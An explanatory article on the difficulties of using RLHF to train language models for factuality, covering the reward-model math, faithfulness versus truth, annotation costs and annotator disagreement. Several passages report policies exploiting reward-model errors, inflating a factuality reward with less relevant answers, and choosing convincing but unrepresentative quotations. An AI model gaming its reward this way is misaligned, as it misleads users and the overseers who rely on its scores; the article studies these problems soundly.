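# Why standard RLHF is hard to apply to factuality: annotation cost, noisy faithfulness labels and coarse preference signals

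## How RLHF works and what it would have to learn about facts

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using people's judgements of its answers. A language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. People compare answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and developers then train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. They use RLHF for qualities that nobody can write down as a formula, such as helpfulness or tone. By the time ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, RLHF was the central step in turning a text predictor into an assistant.

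Assistants trained with RLHF still make statements that are false or that their source documents do not support. RLHF already discourages rude and dangerous answers, so it seems natural to use it against wrong ones too. Whether this can work depends on what annotators judge and how the model learns from their judgments.

### The training pipeline

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) sets out the version of RLHF that later work treats as standard. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 only to predict the next token of web text, and the paper describes the three steps that turned it into InstructGPT.

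The first step is supervised fine-tuning. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the model learned to imitate these answers on roughly 13,000 prompts. The fine-tuned model answers questions instead of continuing them, and it is the starting point for the later steps.

In the second step, the model writes several answers to the same prompt and an annotator ranks them. Ouyang and colleagues showed annotators four to nine answers at a time, because a ranking of *K* answers yields *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs, so four answers give six pairs and nine give 36. Each pair is a pairwise preference, a record that one answer beat another. In some projects annotators also mark how strongly they prefer the winner, on a scale of up to eight points, but Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that training usually reduces this to a win or loss.

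These pairs train the reward model. It is itself a language model, with the layer that picks the next token replaced by one that outputs a single number. To connect numbers with choices, developers use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_w) - r_\theta(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-u}}$$

Here *x* is the prompt, $y_w$ is the answer that won the comparison and $y_l$ is the one that lost. The reward model, with adjustable parameters θ, gives answer *y* the score $r_\theta(x, y)$. The left-hand side is the probability that an annotator picks $y_w$ over $y_l$, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. If one answer scores a point higher, its chance rises to 73%, and if it scores three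 points higher, to 95%.

Training adjusts θ to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. The loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability above. It is 0.13 if the reward model scores the winner two points above the loser, and 2.13 if it scores the winner two points below.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so, as Lambert points out, adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. The scores rank answers but have no natural zero above which an answer counts as acceptable or true. The preference data are also relative. Lambert writes that the chosen answer is often not correct in any absolute sense, only better than the alternatives shown. An annotator can rank a set of answers that are all wrong.

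The third step is the reinforcement learning proper. The language model, now called the policy, writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the policy towards answers that score well. Ouyang and colleagues used an algorithm named proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and about 31,000 prompts, with no human labels at this stage. The policy tries to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\phi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\, r_\theta(x, y) \,\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\phi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \Big]$$

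$\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average, *D* for the collection of prompts, and $\pi_\phi(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the policy, with parameters φ, answers *x* with *y*. The first term is the average score. The second term penalizes the policy for drifting from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the starting model. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log\big(\pi_\phi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over the policy's answers, and it is zero when the two models behave identically. The constant β sets how heavily drift is penalized. An answer that is ten times as likely under the policy as under the starting model contributes a penalty of about 2.3β.

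The penalty is there because the reward model is only an estimate, and its scores become less reliable as the policy's answers move away from the kind it was trained on. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to limit what they call over-optimisation of the reward model. Their full objective also has a third term, which keeps the policy good at predicting ordinary text. No person looks at the answers in the third step, so what the annotators knew or noticed can affect training in this step only through $r_\theta$.

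RLHF is now one stage among several. Lambert contrasts the InstructGPT recipe with Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe from 2024, which used about a million examples for fine-tuning, about a million preference pairs, and then about 10,000 prompts for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In that last stage a program checks the answer, such as the result of a sum, so no learned reward model is needed. Leading models of 2026 go through many such rounds. Learned reward models still matter for long factual answers, which do not fit easily into training with verifiable rewards because, according to *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), no method could check them both deterministically and accurately.

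### Answering from retrieved documents

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches for relevant text before it answers and adds what it finds to the model's prompt. *FoRAG* (Cai, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual pipeline for web search. The system sends the user's question *x* to a search engine, downloads the pages, cuts them into segments, and keeps the few that a retrieval model ranks highest as the retrieved context *z*. The language model then writes its answer *y* one token at a time, using both *x* and *z*. Bing Chat and Perplexity were early commercial examples.

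Retrieval supplies fresh information, but the model can still make claims that this information doesn't support. Cai and colleagues cite audits of early retrieval-based systems in which the references fully supported only about half of the generated statements.

### True, supported, both or neither

A statement is factual if it is true of the world, and faithful if the documents the model received support it. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues drew this distinction in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020), while studying one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles. One article covered the race for London mayor without giving the year of the election. A model's summary correctly put it in 2016, although the model could not have got the year from the article.

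The table shows all four combinations. It extends an example about the FDA, the American drug regulator, from *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025). The retrieved passage in every cell except the lower left is one correct sentence about the approval of the first Ebola vaccine in 2019.

| | Supported by the retrieved context | Not supported by it |
|---|---|---|
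| **True** | "The FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019." | "Merck makes the vaccine." The passage does not mention the manufacturer. |
| **False** | "The FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2016." The search returned a page with the wrong year. | "The FDA rejected the vaccine." The passage reports an approval. |

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, turn the two ideas into explicit tests. They treat an answer *a* as a set of claims *c* and compare it with a reference text *R*. In simplified notation, an answer is a hallucination under the two tests when:

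$$\text{Faithfulness test:}\quad R \not\models c \;\text{ for some } c \in a$$

$$\text{Factual test:}\quad R \models \neg c \;\text{ or }\; c \in F, \;\text{ for some } c \in a$$

The notation $R \models c$ means that the reference gives sufficient evidence for the claim, $R \not\models c$ that it does not, and $R \models \neg c$ that it contradicts the claim. *F* is the set of specific, checkable claims that are false. An answer fails the faithfulness test if any claim lacks support. It fails the factual test only if some claim contradicts the reference or belongs to *F*. The sentence about Merck fails only the faithfulness test, and the wrong year copied from a wrong page fails only the factual test.

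Both tests apply to the whole answer, so an answer with one unsupported statement among twenty gets the same label as one that is entirely invented.

Valjakka and colleagues note that faithfulness is often the intended target in question answering from documents. It is also easier to check, because the evidence is already on the annotator's screen, whereas checking truth can mean researching each claim from scratch. But as the table shows, a faithful answer repeats the errors of its sources, and a model loses credit for adding useful knowledge of its own. Maynez and colleagues were willing to accept true additions in summaries, and reported that researchers had no consensus on whether to do so. In their data the choice made little practical difference, because more than 90% of what models added from outside the article was wrong. Those models were much weaker than today's, but even then the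 ones pretrained on large amounts of text had the highest share of true additions, so such additions (the upper right cell of the table) are probably more common now.

Authors use the word "factual" differently. Cai and colleagues call an answer factual when it is consistent with the retrieved text, a property that Maynez and colleagues call faithfulness. Cai and colleagues' proposal for improving "factuality" therefore aims to make answers better supported by the retrieved text.

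### The reward model that factual training needs

To train for faithfulness, a developer has to replace the general score $r_\theta(x, y)$ with a score $\hat{R}(x, z, y)$ that takes the question, the retrieved context and the answer, and predicts whether the context supports the answer. Cai and colleagues write the conventional method out in this form. An annotator reads all three texts and assigns a label *r*, which in the simplest case is 1 for supported and 0 for unsupported. The reward model outputs a number between 0 and 1, and training minimises

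$$-\big[\, r \log \hat{R}(x, z, y) + (1 - r) \log\big(1 - \hat{R}(x, z, y)\big) \,\big]$$

over the labelled answers. If the label is 1, only the first part counts and the loss falls as the prediction approaches 1; if the label is 0, only the second part counts. Unlike the Bradley–Terry loss, this one has a fixed meaning at each end of the scale. A developer could also keep pairwise comparisons and ask which of two answers the documents support better, but then a pair of badly supported answers still produces a winner.

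The third step is unchanged except that *z* is added to the prompt. The policy writes a complete answer, receives the reward $\hat{R}$ at the last token and no reward at earlier tokens, and is penalized for drift as usual.

A reward model for general preferences can partly judge an answer from its text alone, since fluency and tone are visible there. A reward model for factuality has to check whether the source passages support the answer. The same answer should score 1 with one set of passages and 0 with another, so the model has to compare the two texts in detail, and it can only learn to do so from labels based on the same comparison.

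Researchers have written guidelines for that kind of labelling. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) describes a two-stage procedure for deciding whether identified sources support a model's statements, and tries it on conversational question answering, summarisation and descriptions of tables. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026), annotators labelled each sentence as supported, contradicted, not mentioned or supplementary. The paper counts contradicted and not mentioned as unfaithful, and the other two as faithful.

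### The argument that this is hard

Cai and colleagues explained most explicitly why standard RLHF is hard to apply to factuality. They named two obstacles, the cost of the labels and the sparseness of a holistic reward, which gives a whole answer one score. They designed their own method around these obstacles, using automatic labels and finer rewards. Other researchers have raised further objections, which combine with these two obstacles to form an argument with five premises.

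1. *The labels are expensive.* An annotator has to compare the factual details of a long answer with those of a lengthy reference. Cai and colleagues hold that this takes more time than annotation for other language generation tasks, and *Learning to Reason for Factuality* likewise describes human checking of long answers as slow and costly.

2. *The labels are noisy.* A subtle error in a long text can escape even a vigilant annotator, as Chen and colleagues observe. They also expect the mistakes to be systematic, so that they depend on the content of the sample instead of striking at random. A model can learn a systematic mistake as if it were part of the task.

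3. *An overall preference weighs truth too little.* Annotators who choose the better answer make one judgement about everything at once, and *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) warns that this judgement may ignore factual errors. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, of a course on RLHF, lists honesty as one item that the score compresses together with helpfulness, tone, format, length and taste. The instructions can tilt the balance further. Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness first when they collected training data, and asked annotators to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation. Their annotators did record hallucinations with a separate yes-or-no mark, but the reward model's loss used only the rankings.

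4. *One score per answer is too coarse to learn from.* When an answer of several hundred tokens receives a low score at its last token, nothing in the score identifies the sentence that caused it. Cai and colleagues argue that the problem grows with the length of the answer.

5. *The reward model inherits these faults and the policy exploits them.* Biases in preference data pass into the trained model, and optimising too hard against the reward amplifies them, according to Lambert. Even a reward aimed at facts leaves openings: *Learning to Reason for Factuality* describes how a policy can inflate such a reward with answers that are less relevant to the question.

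If all five hold, a developer who applies standard RLHF will spend a lot of money on a reward model that makes systematic errors, and the policy trained on it will learn to exploit those errors.

Reducing one of these problems can make another worse. Developers can avoid the trouble with overall preferences by asking annotators directly whether the documents support the answer, but that question is slow to answer and prone to error. Using more annotators for each answer averages out random mistakes, but it multiplies the cost and does much less about mistakes that most annotators share. Marking every sentence gives the policy a more precise signal but requires more judgements. An automatic checker, if it were accurate enough, would remove most of the expense and noise of human labelling, but a single score for a long answer would still be just as coarse.

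## What it costs to check an answer against its sources

Annotators must read the sources as well as the answer to label its faithfulness, so the cost of a label depends mostly on how much text they have to compare.

### What the annotator does

For *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) hired annotators to mark unsupported text in nearly 18,000 answers that models wrote from supplied documents. One question was how to prepare for an ultrasound. The retrieved passage recommends weeks 20 to 32 of pregnancy for a 3D scan and adds that the best pictures come between weeks 24 and 30. The model's answer recommends weeks 20 to 32 for the best pictures. That range is in the passage, but the annotator has to notice that the model attached it to the wrong claim.

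To label a whole answer this way, an annotator has to:

1. split the answer into separate statements;
2. find the passage that bears on each one;
3. compare the details, such as names, dates, quantities and conditions;
4. decide whether a statement that the passage only implies is a fair inference or an addition;
5. search the rest of the context before calling a statement unsupported.

The last step can take the most reading, because an annotator can stop at one sentence that supports a statement but must check the whole context to establish that there is none. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, had three professional annotators check 1,952 claims from 170 model answers about topics of misinformation in Japan. The annotators judged whether claims were true using only web pages that the researchers supplied, so the reading resembles a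 faithfulness check. Each annotator went through up to ten pages per claim in a fixed order and stopped as soon as the evidence was sufficient for a judgment. For 29% of the claims, no page provided sufficient evidence, so the annotators had to go through every page.

The work therefore grows with the length of both the answer and the context. If an answer contains *n* statements and the context *m* passages, an annotator may need to make up to *n* × *m* comparisons. In Niwa and colleagues' study, answers had about 11 claims each and each claim had about nine candidate pages, or roughly 100 claim-page pairs per answer. Doubling both lengths would give about 400. Annotators rarely need to make every comparison, since they remember what they have read, and Niu and colleagues reduced the reading further by showing annotators six answers to the same prompt together.

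Researchers also keep the task small. Niu and colleagues chose questions about daily life and kept only three passages for each, to make annotation easier. Niwa and colleagues left out PDF files because documents of dozens of pages would have cost too much to check. Most reported times therefore come from easier material than a deployed system might retrieve. Longer or more technical texts take more time. Annotators for *When Reviews Disagree* (2026) needed 30 to 40 minutes to find and grade the contradictions between two peer reviews of a scientific paper. For *DocScope* (2026), a test of how well models understand long documents, 13 annotators spent 260 hours selecting pages, highlighting evidence and writing answers.

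### Reported times and pay

Several other teams have published what they paid. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, collected error labels for answers to ambiguous factual questions. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, hired freelance fact-checkers to check biographies. Shaib, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Summarizing, Simplifying, and Synthesizing Medical Evidence Using GPT-3 (with Varying Success)*, hired people with medical training to check summaries of clinical trials. Chang, Tomanek and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Hallucination and Coverage Errors in Retrieval Augmented Generation for Controversial Topics*, studied answers that present both sides of a dispute.

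| Source | What one label covers | Time | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Errors in a short answer, with the relevant passages supplied | About 6 minutes | $1.65 ($16.50 an hour) |
| Chiang and Lee | A biography of about 21 facts, already split by a model, with the Wikipedia pages supplied | 3 to 5 minutes | $2 ($24 to $40 an hour) |
| Shaib and colleagues | A technical and a plain-language summary of one medical abstract | 15 to 20 minutes | A little over $3,700 for three annotators |
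| Niu and colleagues | Unsupported text in an answer, with its type | — | $25 an hour |
| Chang and colleagues | An answer based on two to six one-line arguments | About 1 minute | $49 an hour, to the annotation company |
| Niwa and colleagues | One claim, with up to ten web pages | 3 minutes | $2.50 (about $50 an hour, to the annotation company) |

The one-minute figure comes from dividing the 25 hours that Chang and colleagues paid for by 1,370 labels, five for each of 274 answers. Their annotators had only a handful of short arguments to compare. Checking took longer in Niwa and colleagues' study, where three minutes per claim adds up to about 35 minutes for one annotator to check one answer, or $86 for all three annotators. Chiang and Lee's annotators checked more facts in a tenth of that time, but a model had already split the answers into facts, and the annotators had an encyclopedia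 page on each person who shared the subject's name.

Annotators' hourly pay varies with their country and expertise. *KoBLEX* (2025), a test of legal question answering, paid Korean legal experts 40,000 won an hour (about $30), roughly four times the minimum wage, to revise and evaluate questions and answers. *LexPilot* (2026) paid reviewers in China $15 an hour if they had a master's degree in law and $7 if they were undergraduates. Time per answer varies far more than these wages, so a developer can save more by shortening the task than by finding cheaper annotators.

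These figures only partly support the claim by Cai and colleagues that factual labels take longer than labels for other kinds of text generation. In Wu and colleagues' study, marking errors took no longer than comparing whole answers. It also took less than half of the 15 minutes another team reported for writing an answer to the same kind of question. But the passages in Wu and colleagues' study were short and relevant, and the long documents Cai and colleagues had in mind would take longer to read.

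### A budget for one round of labels

Suppose a developer wants 10,000 pairs of answers for a reward model, with two faithfulness labels on every answer. At Wu and colleagues' speed and Niu and colleagues' wage, the cost is:

$$10{,}000 \times 2 \text{ answers} \times 2 \text{ labels} \times 6 \text{ minutes} = 4{,}000 \text{ hours}, \qquad 4{,}000 \times \$25 = \$100{,}000$$

The estimate depends heavily on the six-minute figure. With arguments as short as those Chang and colleagues used, and at their pay rate, the same 40,000 labels would cost about $36,000. Producing them with Niwa and colleagues' claim-by-claim procedure would take 23,000 hours and cost about $1.15 million.

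Much of this money goes to checking answers in which annotators find no error, so each error costs more to find as models improve. Niu and colleagues note that errors are rare enough in retrieval-based answers to require a substantial increase in annotation. In their question-answering data, Llama-2-7B, a small open model from 2023, made an unsupported statement in 510 of 989 answers, and GPT-4 did so in 48. At six minutes an answer, an annotator would find a faulty answer about every 12 minutes with Llama-2-7B and about every two hours with GPT-4.

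Rare errors are a particular problem for pairwise comparison, because the reward model can learn to value faithfulness only from pairs in which one answer is more faithful than the other. If each answer independently contains an error with probability *p*, then 2*p*(1 − *p*) of the pairs will have one faulty and one clean answer. At GPT-4's rate of just under 5%, this is about 9%, so only about 920 of the developer's 10,000 pairs would be useful. The real number would probably be lower, because a question that produces one faulty answer is likely to produce another.

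Developers can choose questions that cause more errors, or add errors themselves. Chang and colleagues found errors in only 20% of answers even when they made the model's word choices more random, so they created more by deleting arguments from the list that the model was supposed to have used. An answer that mentioned a deleted argument became unfaithful without any change to its text. This takes little work, but the added errors are all of one simple kind, a whole argument without a source, and a reward model would learn little from them about errors like the wrong weeks in the ultrasound answer.

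The developer also has to keep buying labels during training, because the policy's errors change. For example, the policy might begin by inventing dates, so the annotators mark many invented dates. Training then removes most of them, and the remaining errors are of other kinds, such as conclusions stronger than the source allows. The old labels contain few examples of these, so the reward model judges them badly. Faithfulness labels stay correct as long as the answer and its passages stay the same, but labels for truth can become outdated as the world changes. Niwa and colleagues dated each of their truth labels and found that the answers to 46% of their questions could change over time.

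In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) dealt with the changing policy by repeating the whole cycle six times. They were training GopherCite, a DeepMind model that answers questions with quotations. In each round, they collected new ratings of answers from their best current models and added them to the old ones. Six rounds at the budget above would cost $600,000.

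Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) may have seen an effect of mismatched labels in *WebGPT*. They trained a version of GPT-3 to search the web, first by imitating people and then with a reward model. When they used the reward model only to pick the best of 64 answers from the imitation-trained model, annotators preferred the chosen answer to that model's ordinary answers 68% of the time. When they used reinforcement learning to train the policy against the same reward model, annotators preferred the new policy's answers to the same baseline 58% of the time. *WebGPT* gives one possible explanation: most of the reward model's training data came from imitation and best-of-many selection, so reinforcement learning could exploit its mistakes more easily. It also lists other possible causes, including the extra computation that 64 attempts allow.

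### Whether money is the limit

Cost determines what university researchers can study. Shaib and colleagues write that the expense of medical experts limited the scale of their evaluation. Chiang and Lee had two annotators label a tenth of their 300 biographies and one annotator label the rest.

A large AI laboratory can afford either $100,000 or $1.15 million, and it can finish the work sooner by hiring more annotators. *When Reviews Disagree* limited its annotators to six hours a day to reduce fatigue. At that pace, 100 people would finish 4,000 hours of work in seven working days, but it is hard to find 100 people whose labels are good enough to use.

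OpenAI and DeepMind both had to select their annotators carefully. Nakano and colleagues at OpenAI gave applicants a paid trial of several hours and checked their work by hand. Most of their 56 annotators had at least an undergraduate degree, and five of them supplied about half of the data. The average times in the paper suggest that all of the data took about 5,100 hours, or roughly 500 hours for each of those five. Menick and colleagues at DeepMind had raters compare answers that the researchers had already judged, and kept only the raters who agreed with them on at least 85% of the comparisons. A laboratory can pay for more screening, but its own researchers have to supply the reference judgements, and fewer people are qualified to check answers in law or medicine.

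Labels are expensive for small research groups and for long or specialised documents. Cost is a weak objection for a rich laboratory working with ordinary questions and short passages, whose harder problem is finding qualified people to read carefully.

### Making the model quote its evidence

WebGPT and GopherCite were early attempts to reduce how much annotators had to read. Both models had to quote evidence for their answers, so annotators could judge a few quotations instead of searching whole documents.

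WebGPT used a text-only browser to search, follow links, scroll and copy extracts from pages, then wrote an answer from those extracts. Nakano and colleagues considered it difficult and subjective to research whether a claim was true, so they asked annotators to judge only whether a reliable reference or common knowledge supported it.

In the full procedure, annotators rated how much they trusted the references and marked the support and relevance of each claim. They did the same for a second answer, then compared the two on several criteria before giving an overall verdict. A comparison took about ten minutes on average, even though most of the steps were optional in nine out of ten cases. Nakano and colleagues collected about 21,500 comparisons and used only the overall verdicts for training. They tried having the reward model predict some of the other annotations, but this did not make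 it significantly more accurate.

Annotators preferred the best WebGPT version's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the top-voted answers on Reddit 69% of the time. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, 75% of its answers were true, and 54% were both true and informative.

GopherCite reduced the reading further. It gave a short answer followed by a quotation from one document, and the software ensured that the quotation matched the document word for word. Raters saw the question, the answer and the quotation. They marked whether the answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation was enough to support it, then chose between two such answers. Menick and colleagues trained the reward model on 33,242 of these rated pairs.

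Raters found GopherCite's answers both plausible and supported for 80% of a set of short factual questions and 67% of a set that asked for explanations. When the system declined to answer the roughly 30% of questions whose best answers had the lowest reward scores, these figures rose to 90% and 80%.

More recent evidence suggests that judging from a quotation is fairly reliable. Niwa and colleagues gave two new annotators 50 claims and the passages the original annotators had relied on. Both gave the same factuality label as the original annotators for 94% of the claims.

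But a real quotation can still mislead. GopherCite answered "wings" when asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, and quoted a page about the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses with controversial books, it answered that they burn them and quoted a summary of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Raters marked both answers as supported. Across all of TruthfulQA, raters found 59% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported, but only 22% were truthful and informative.

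Those failures concern truth, but quotations can also hide a lack of faithfulness. In GopherCite, the reward model received the same quotation as the raters but not the rest of the context *z*, so it scored the answer *y* against only a short extract. If the next paragraph of the document qualifies or contradicts the extract, neither the raters nor the reward model can take that into account. The quotation saves so much time because nobody searches the rest of the context, but that search would have revealed the problem. Nakano and colleagues warn that their procedure also rewards a model for choosing references that annotators will find convincing, even if those references do not represent the evidence fairly.

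Some true statements have no quotation to support them. Menick and colleagues give the example that no American president was ever an AI researcher, which a model could support only by listing the occupations of all the presidents. A policy that earns reward only for quotable claims will tend to avoid such statements, or to choose false ones that have a supporting quotation. Both teams suggested training models to look for evidence against an answer as well as for it. Annotators would then see what a one-sided selection leaves out, but they would have more to read.

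## When annotators disagree about whether a source supports an answer

Two careful annotators with plenty of time can still label the same answer differently. One may have missed an error. They also may not have been told exactly what counts as support, in which case both labels may be reasonable.

### What counts as supported

A quick test of support is to put "according to the citation" in front of a statement and ask whether the result is accurate. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) included this test in its instructions to an LLM judge, a language model prompted to label outputs in place of a person. The test works well for close paraphrases, but it doesn't specify how much inference or background knowledge a reader may use.

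Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, define the possibilities more strictly. In the notation used earlier, *R* is the reference text and *c* a claim. Ding and colleagues add *E*, which stands for knowledge of the world outside the text:

- *Explicitly supported*: $R \models c$, and the text contains an equivalent of every event, relation and state in the claim.
- *Implicitly supported*: $R \models c$, but the reader has to draw an inference.
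- *Out-dependent*: $R \not\models c$, but $R \cup E \models c$, so the claim follows only with outside knowledge.
- *Fabricated*: the claim follows neither from the text nor from the text plus outside knowledge, and the text doesn't contradict it.
- *Contradicting*: $R \models \neg c$.

One of their examples is a news article about the golfer Jack Nicklaus, who first wore "a green jacket" in 1963 and collected his sixth in 1986. A model's summary credits him with six wins at the Masters Tournament. A golf fan would call this claim supported because the winner of the Masters receives a green jacket, but someone who doesn't follow golf could not find the Masters wins in the article. In their guidelines, Rashkin and colleagues ask annotators to judge as a "generic hearer" would. Ding and colleagues object that real annotators differ in culture and expertise.

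Of 2,044 labelled sentences from 412 summaries, about 74% were supported, 15% were fabricated or contradicted the source, and 9% were "out-dependent", meaning that checking them requires outside knowledge. The summaries averaged five sentences, so if out-dependent sentences were distributed randomly, about 38% of summaries would contain at least one. Without a rule on outside knowledge, each annotator has to decide how to label these sentences.

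### Hard cases

Niu and colleagues counted true facts as hallucinations if the source didn't mention them, because models often get detailed facts wrong and their knowledge can be out of date. They also tagged each one as possibly true, so that other researchers could decide differently. In their question-answering data, 29% of the marked passages carry this tag, and a developer who accepts true additions would not count these as errors.

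Chen and colleagues used a different rule, which let annotators look up general terms and concepts but not specific people, dates or events. One article quoted "Docter" defending a fifth *Toy Story* film, and the model's answer called him Pete Docter, the chief creative officer of Pixar. Under their guidelines, the correct label is "not mentioned" because the article doesn't give his position. The same guidelines would arguably let an annotator look up what a green jacket is and mark the golf sentence as supported.

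Annotation standards differ on which inferences a source supports. Chen and colleagues count an answer as supported if it says a company handles fulfilment logistics and the article states that the company will "pick, pack, ship" products. Niu and colleagues were stricter. When a model wrote "cooked onions" about a recipe in which onions are stirred into mashed potatoes, they marked "cooked" as baseless, though some readers would consider it an obvious inference.

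Niu and colleagues also had models describe restaurants from structured records, in which a field such as outdoor seating could be true, false or null. Models often treated null as "no" and wrote that the restaurant had no outdoor seating. Niu and colleagues decided that null means "unknown" and marked these statements as errors. They account for 209 of the 354 errors found in GPT-4's descriptions, but only 69 of the 384 in GPT-3.5's. Under this rule the two models look about equally unreliable, but if null meant "no", GPT-4 would have 145 errors and GPT-3.5 would have 315.

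A model can keep a source's facts but change their strength. Chang and colleagues give the example of "consensus" becoming "unanimity", which they classed as an ambiguous error, separate from wholly invented arguments. *MEMERAG* (Cruz Blandón, Talur and colleagues, 2025), a set of labelled answers in five languages, counts a shift of nuance as one of several ways a sentence can be unsupported. Annotators chose this category for 6.8% of English sentences and 0.6% of German ones. The questions and answers differed between languages, so the gap may reflect the material as well as the annotators.

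Annotators can disagree because a sentence has two meanings. One summary in Ding and colleagues' data says a chemical plant "was relocated from Xiamen due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007". The article dates the protests to 2007 but not the move, so the label depends on whether "in 2007" refers to the move or only to the protests. Fewer than 1% of their sentences were ambiguous in this way. Unclear rules about outside knowledge affected far more sentences.

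### The ultrasound answer again

Niu and colleagues sorted errors into four types by whether the text conflicts with the source or adds to it, and whether the error is evident or subtle.

| Type | The source | The model's text |
|---|---|---|
| Evident conflict | About 500 injured people went to Kathmandu for treatment, most of them by road. | A team airlifted 500 injured people to Kathmandu. |
| Subtle conflict | The government can refuse "disparaging" trademarks. | The law prohibits "disqualified" trademarks. |
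| Evident baseless information | A couple divorced in 1968. | The couple divorced in 1968 but later reconciled. |
| Subtle baseless information | A customer praises the happy hour. | The happy hour runs daily from 4 pm to 7 pm. |

The boundaries between the types are debatable. The invented opening hours in the last row are specific and easy to check, so another annotator might well label them evident.

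The ultrasound answer from the previous section is Niu and colleagues' main example of an evident conflict. It recommends weeks 20 to 32 "for the best pictures", but the passage gives that range only for good pictures. A woman who followed this advice and booked a scan in week 21 would miss the best weeks according to the passage, 24 to 30, which is a good reason to mark the answer as unsupported.

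But annotators could dispute the label. The answer could mean only that the appointment should fall somewhere in that range, which is true because weeks 24 to 30 lie inside it. The passage itself states that 3D scans are "best performed" between weeks 20 and 32. A lenient annotator could accept the sentence as a loose paraphrase. A stricter one could agree that it is wrong but call the conflict subtle, because both numbers come from the passage and the only error is changing "good" to "best".

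On balance, "unsupported" is the better label, because the answer promises the best pictures but leaves out the weeks that provide them. The word "evident" is harder to defend. Annotators could also disagree about which words to mark. Niu and colleagues marked eleven words, from "between" to "pictures", although changing "best" to "good" would correct the sentence.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items that two annotators label the same way. It can look impressive when errors are rare. Suppose annotators A and B each label 100 answers:

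| | B: supported | B: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| **A: supported** | 85 | 5 |
| **A: unsupported** | 5 | 5 |

They agree on 90 answers. Yet at least one of them objected to 15 answers, and they agreed on only five of those.

Chance-corrected measures subtract the agreement that two people would reach by guessing. Cohen's kappa assumes that each annotator guesses "supported" as often as they actually chose it, here 90% of the time. Two such guessers would agree on $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$ of the answers. With $p_o$ for the observed agreement and $p_e$ for the agreement expected by chance,

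$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.90 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.44$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If each annotator had marked half of the answers as unsupported, the same 90% raw agreement would give a kappa of 0.80.

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two annotators, and Krippendorff's alpha also handles missing labels. In this example alpha is 0.45, almost the same as kappa. Gwet's AC1 estimates chance agreement differently, using $2\pi(1-\pi)$ for two labels, where π is the average share of one label. Here that estimate is 0.18 instead of 0.82, so the same labels that have a kappa of 0.44 have an AC1 of 0.88. A high AC1 does not show that annotators agree on the rare errors.

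### How often people agree

| Source | What people labelled | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|
| Niu and colleagues | Whole answers of about 130 words | 91.8% (raw) |
| | Exact passages within them | 78.8% (raw) |
| Cai and colleagues | Whole long answers in Chinese | 69.5% (raw) |
| | Single sentences | 93.1% (raw) |
| Chang and colleagues | Answers based on a few one-line arguments | 0.60 (alpha) |
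| Cruz Blandón and colleagues | Sentences, as supported or not | 0.84 to 0.93 (AC1) |
| | Sentences, with the type of support or error | 0.18 to 0.63 (AC1) |
| Chen and colleagues | Answers to questions about documents, some very long | 0.46 (Fleiss' kappa) |

The studies used different texts, instructions and measures, so the rows don't form a ranking. Annotators can disagree even when the sources are very short. Chang and colleagues' alpha was only 0.60 for invented arguments, compared with 0.73 for arguments that the answer had left out. The majority label from five annotators matched the researchers' own label for invented arguments 90% of the time.

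To check their automatic labels, Cai and colleagues recruited ten native Chinese speakers to review 200 answers in two rounds, with one randomly chosen annotator per answer in each round. The two annotators gave the whole answer the same label in 69.5% of cases. GPT-4's labels matched the human labels more often, on 77.0% of whole answers and 95.5% of sentences. Cai and colleagues attribute the low agreement between annotators to the difficulty of comparing two long texts.

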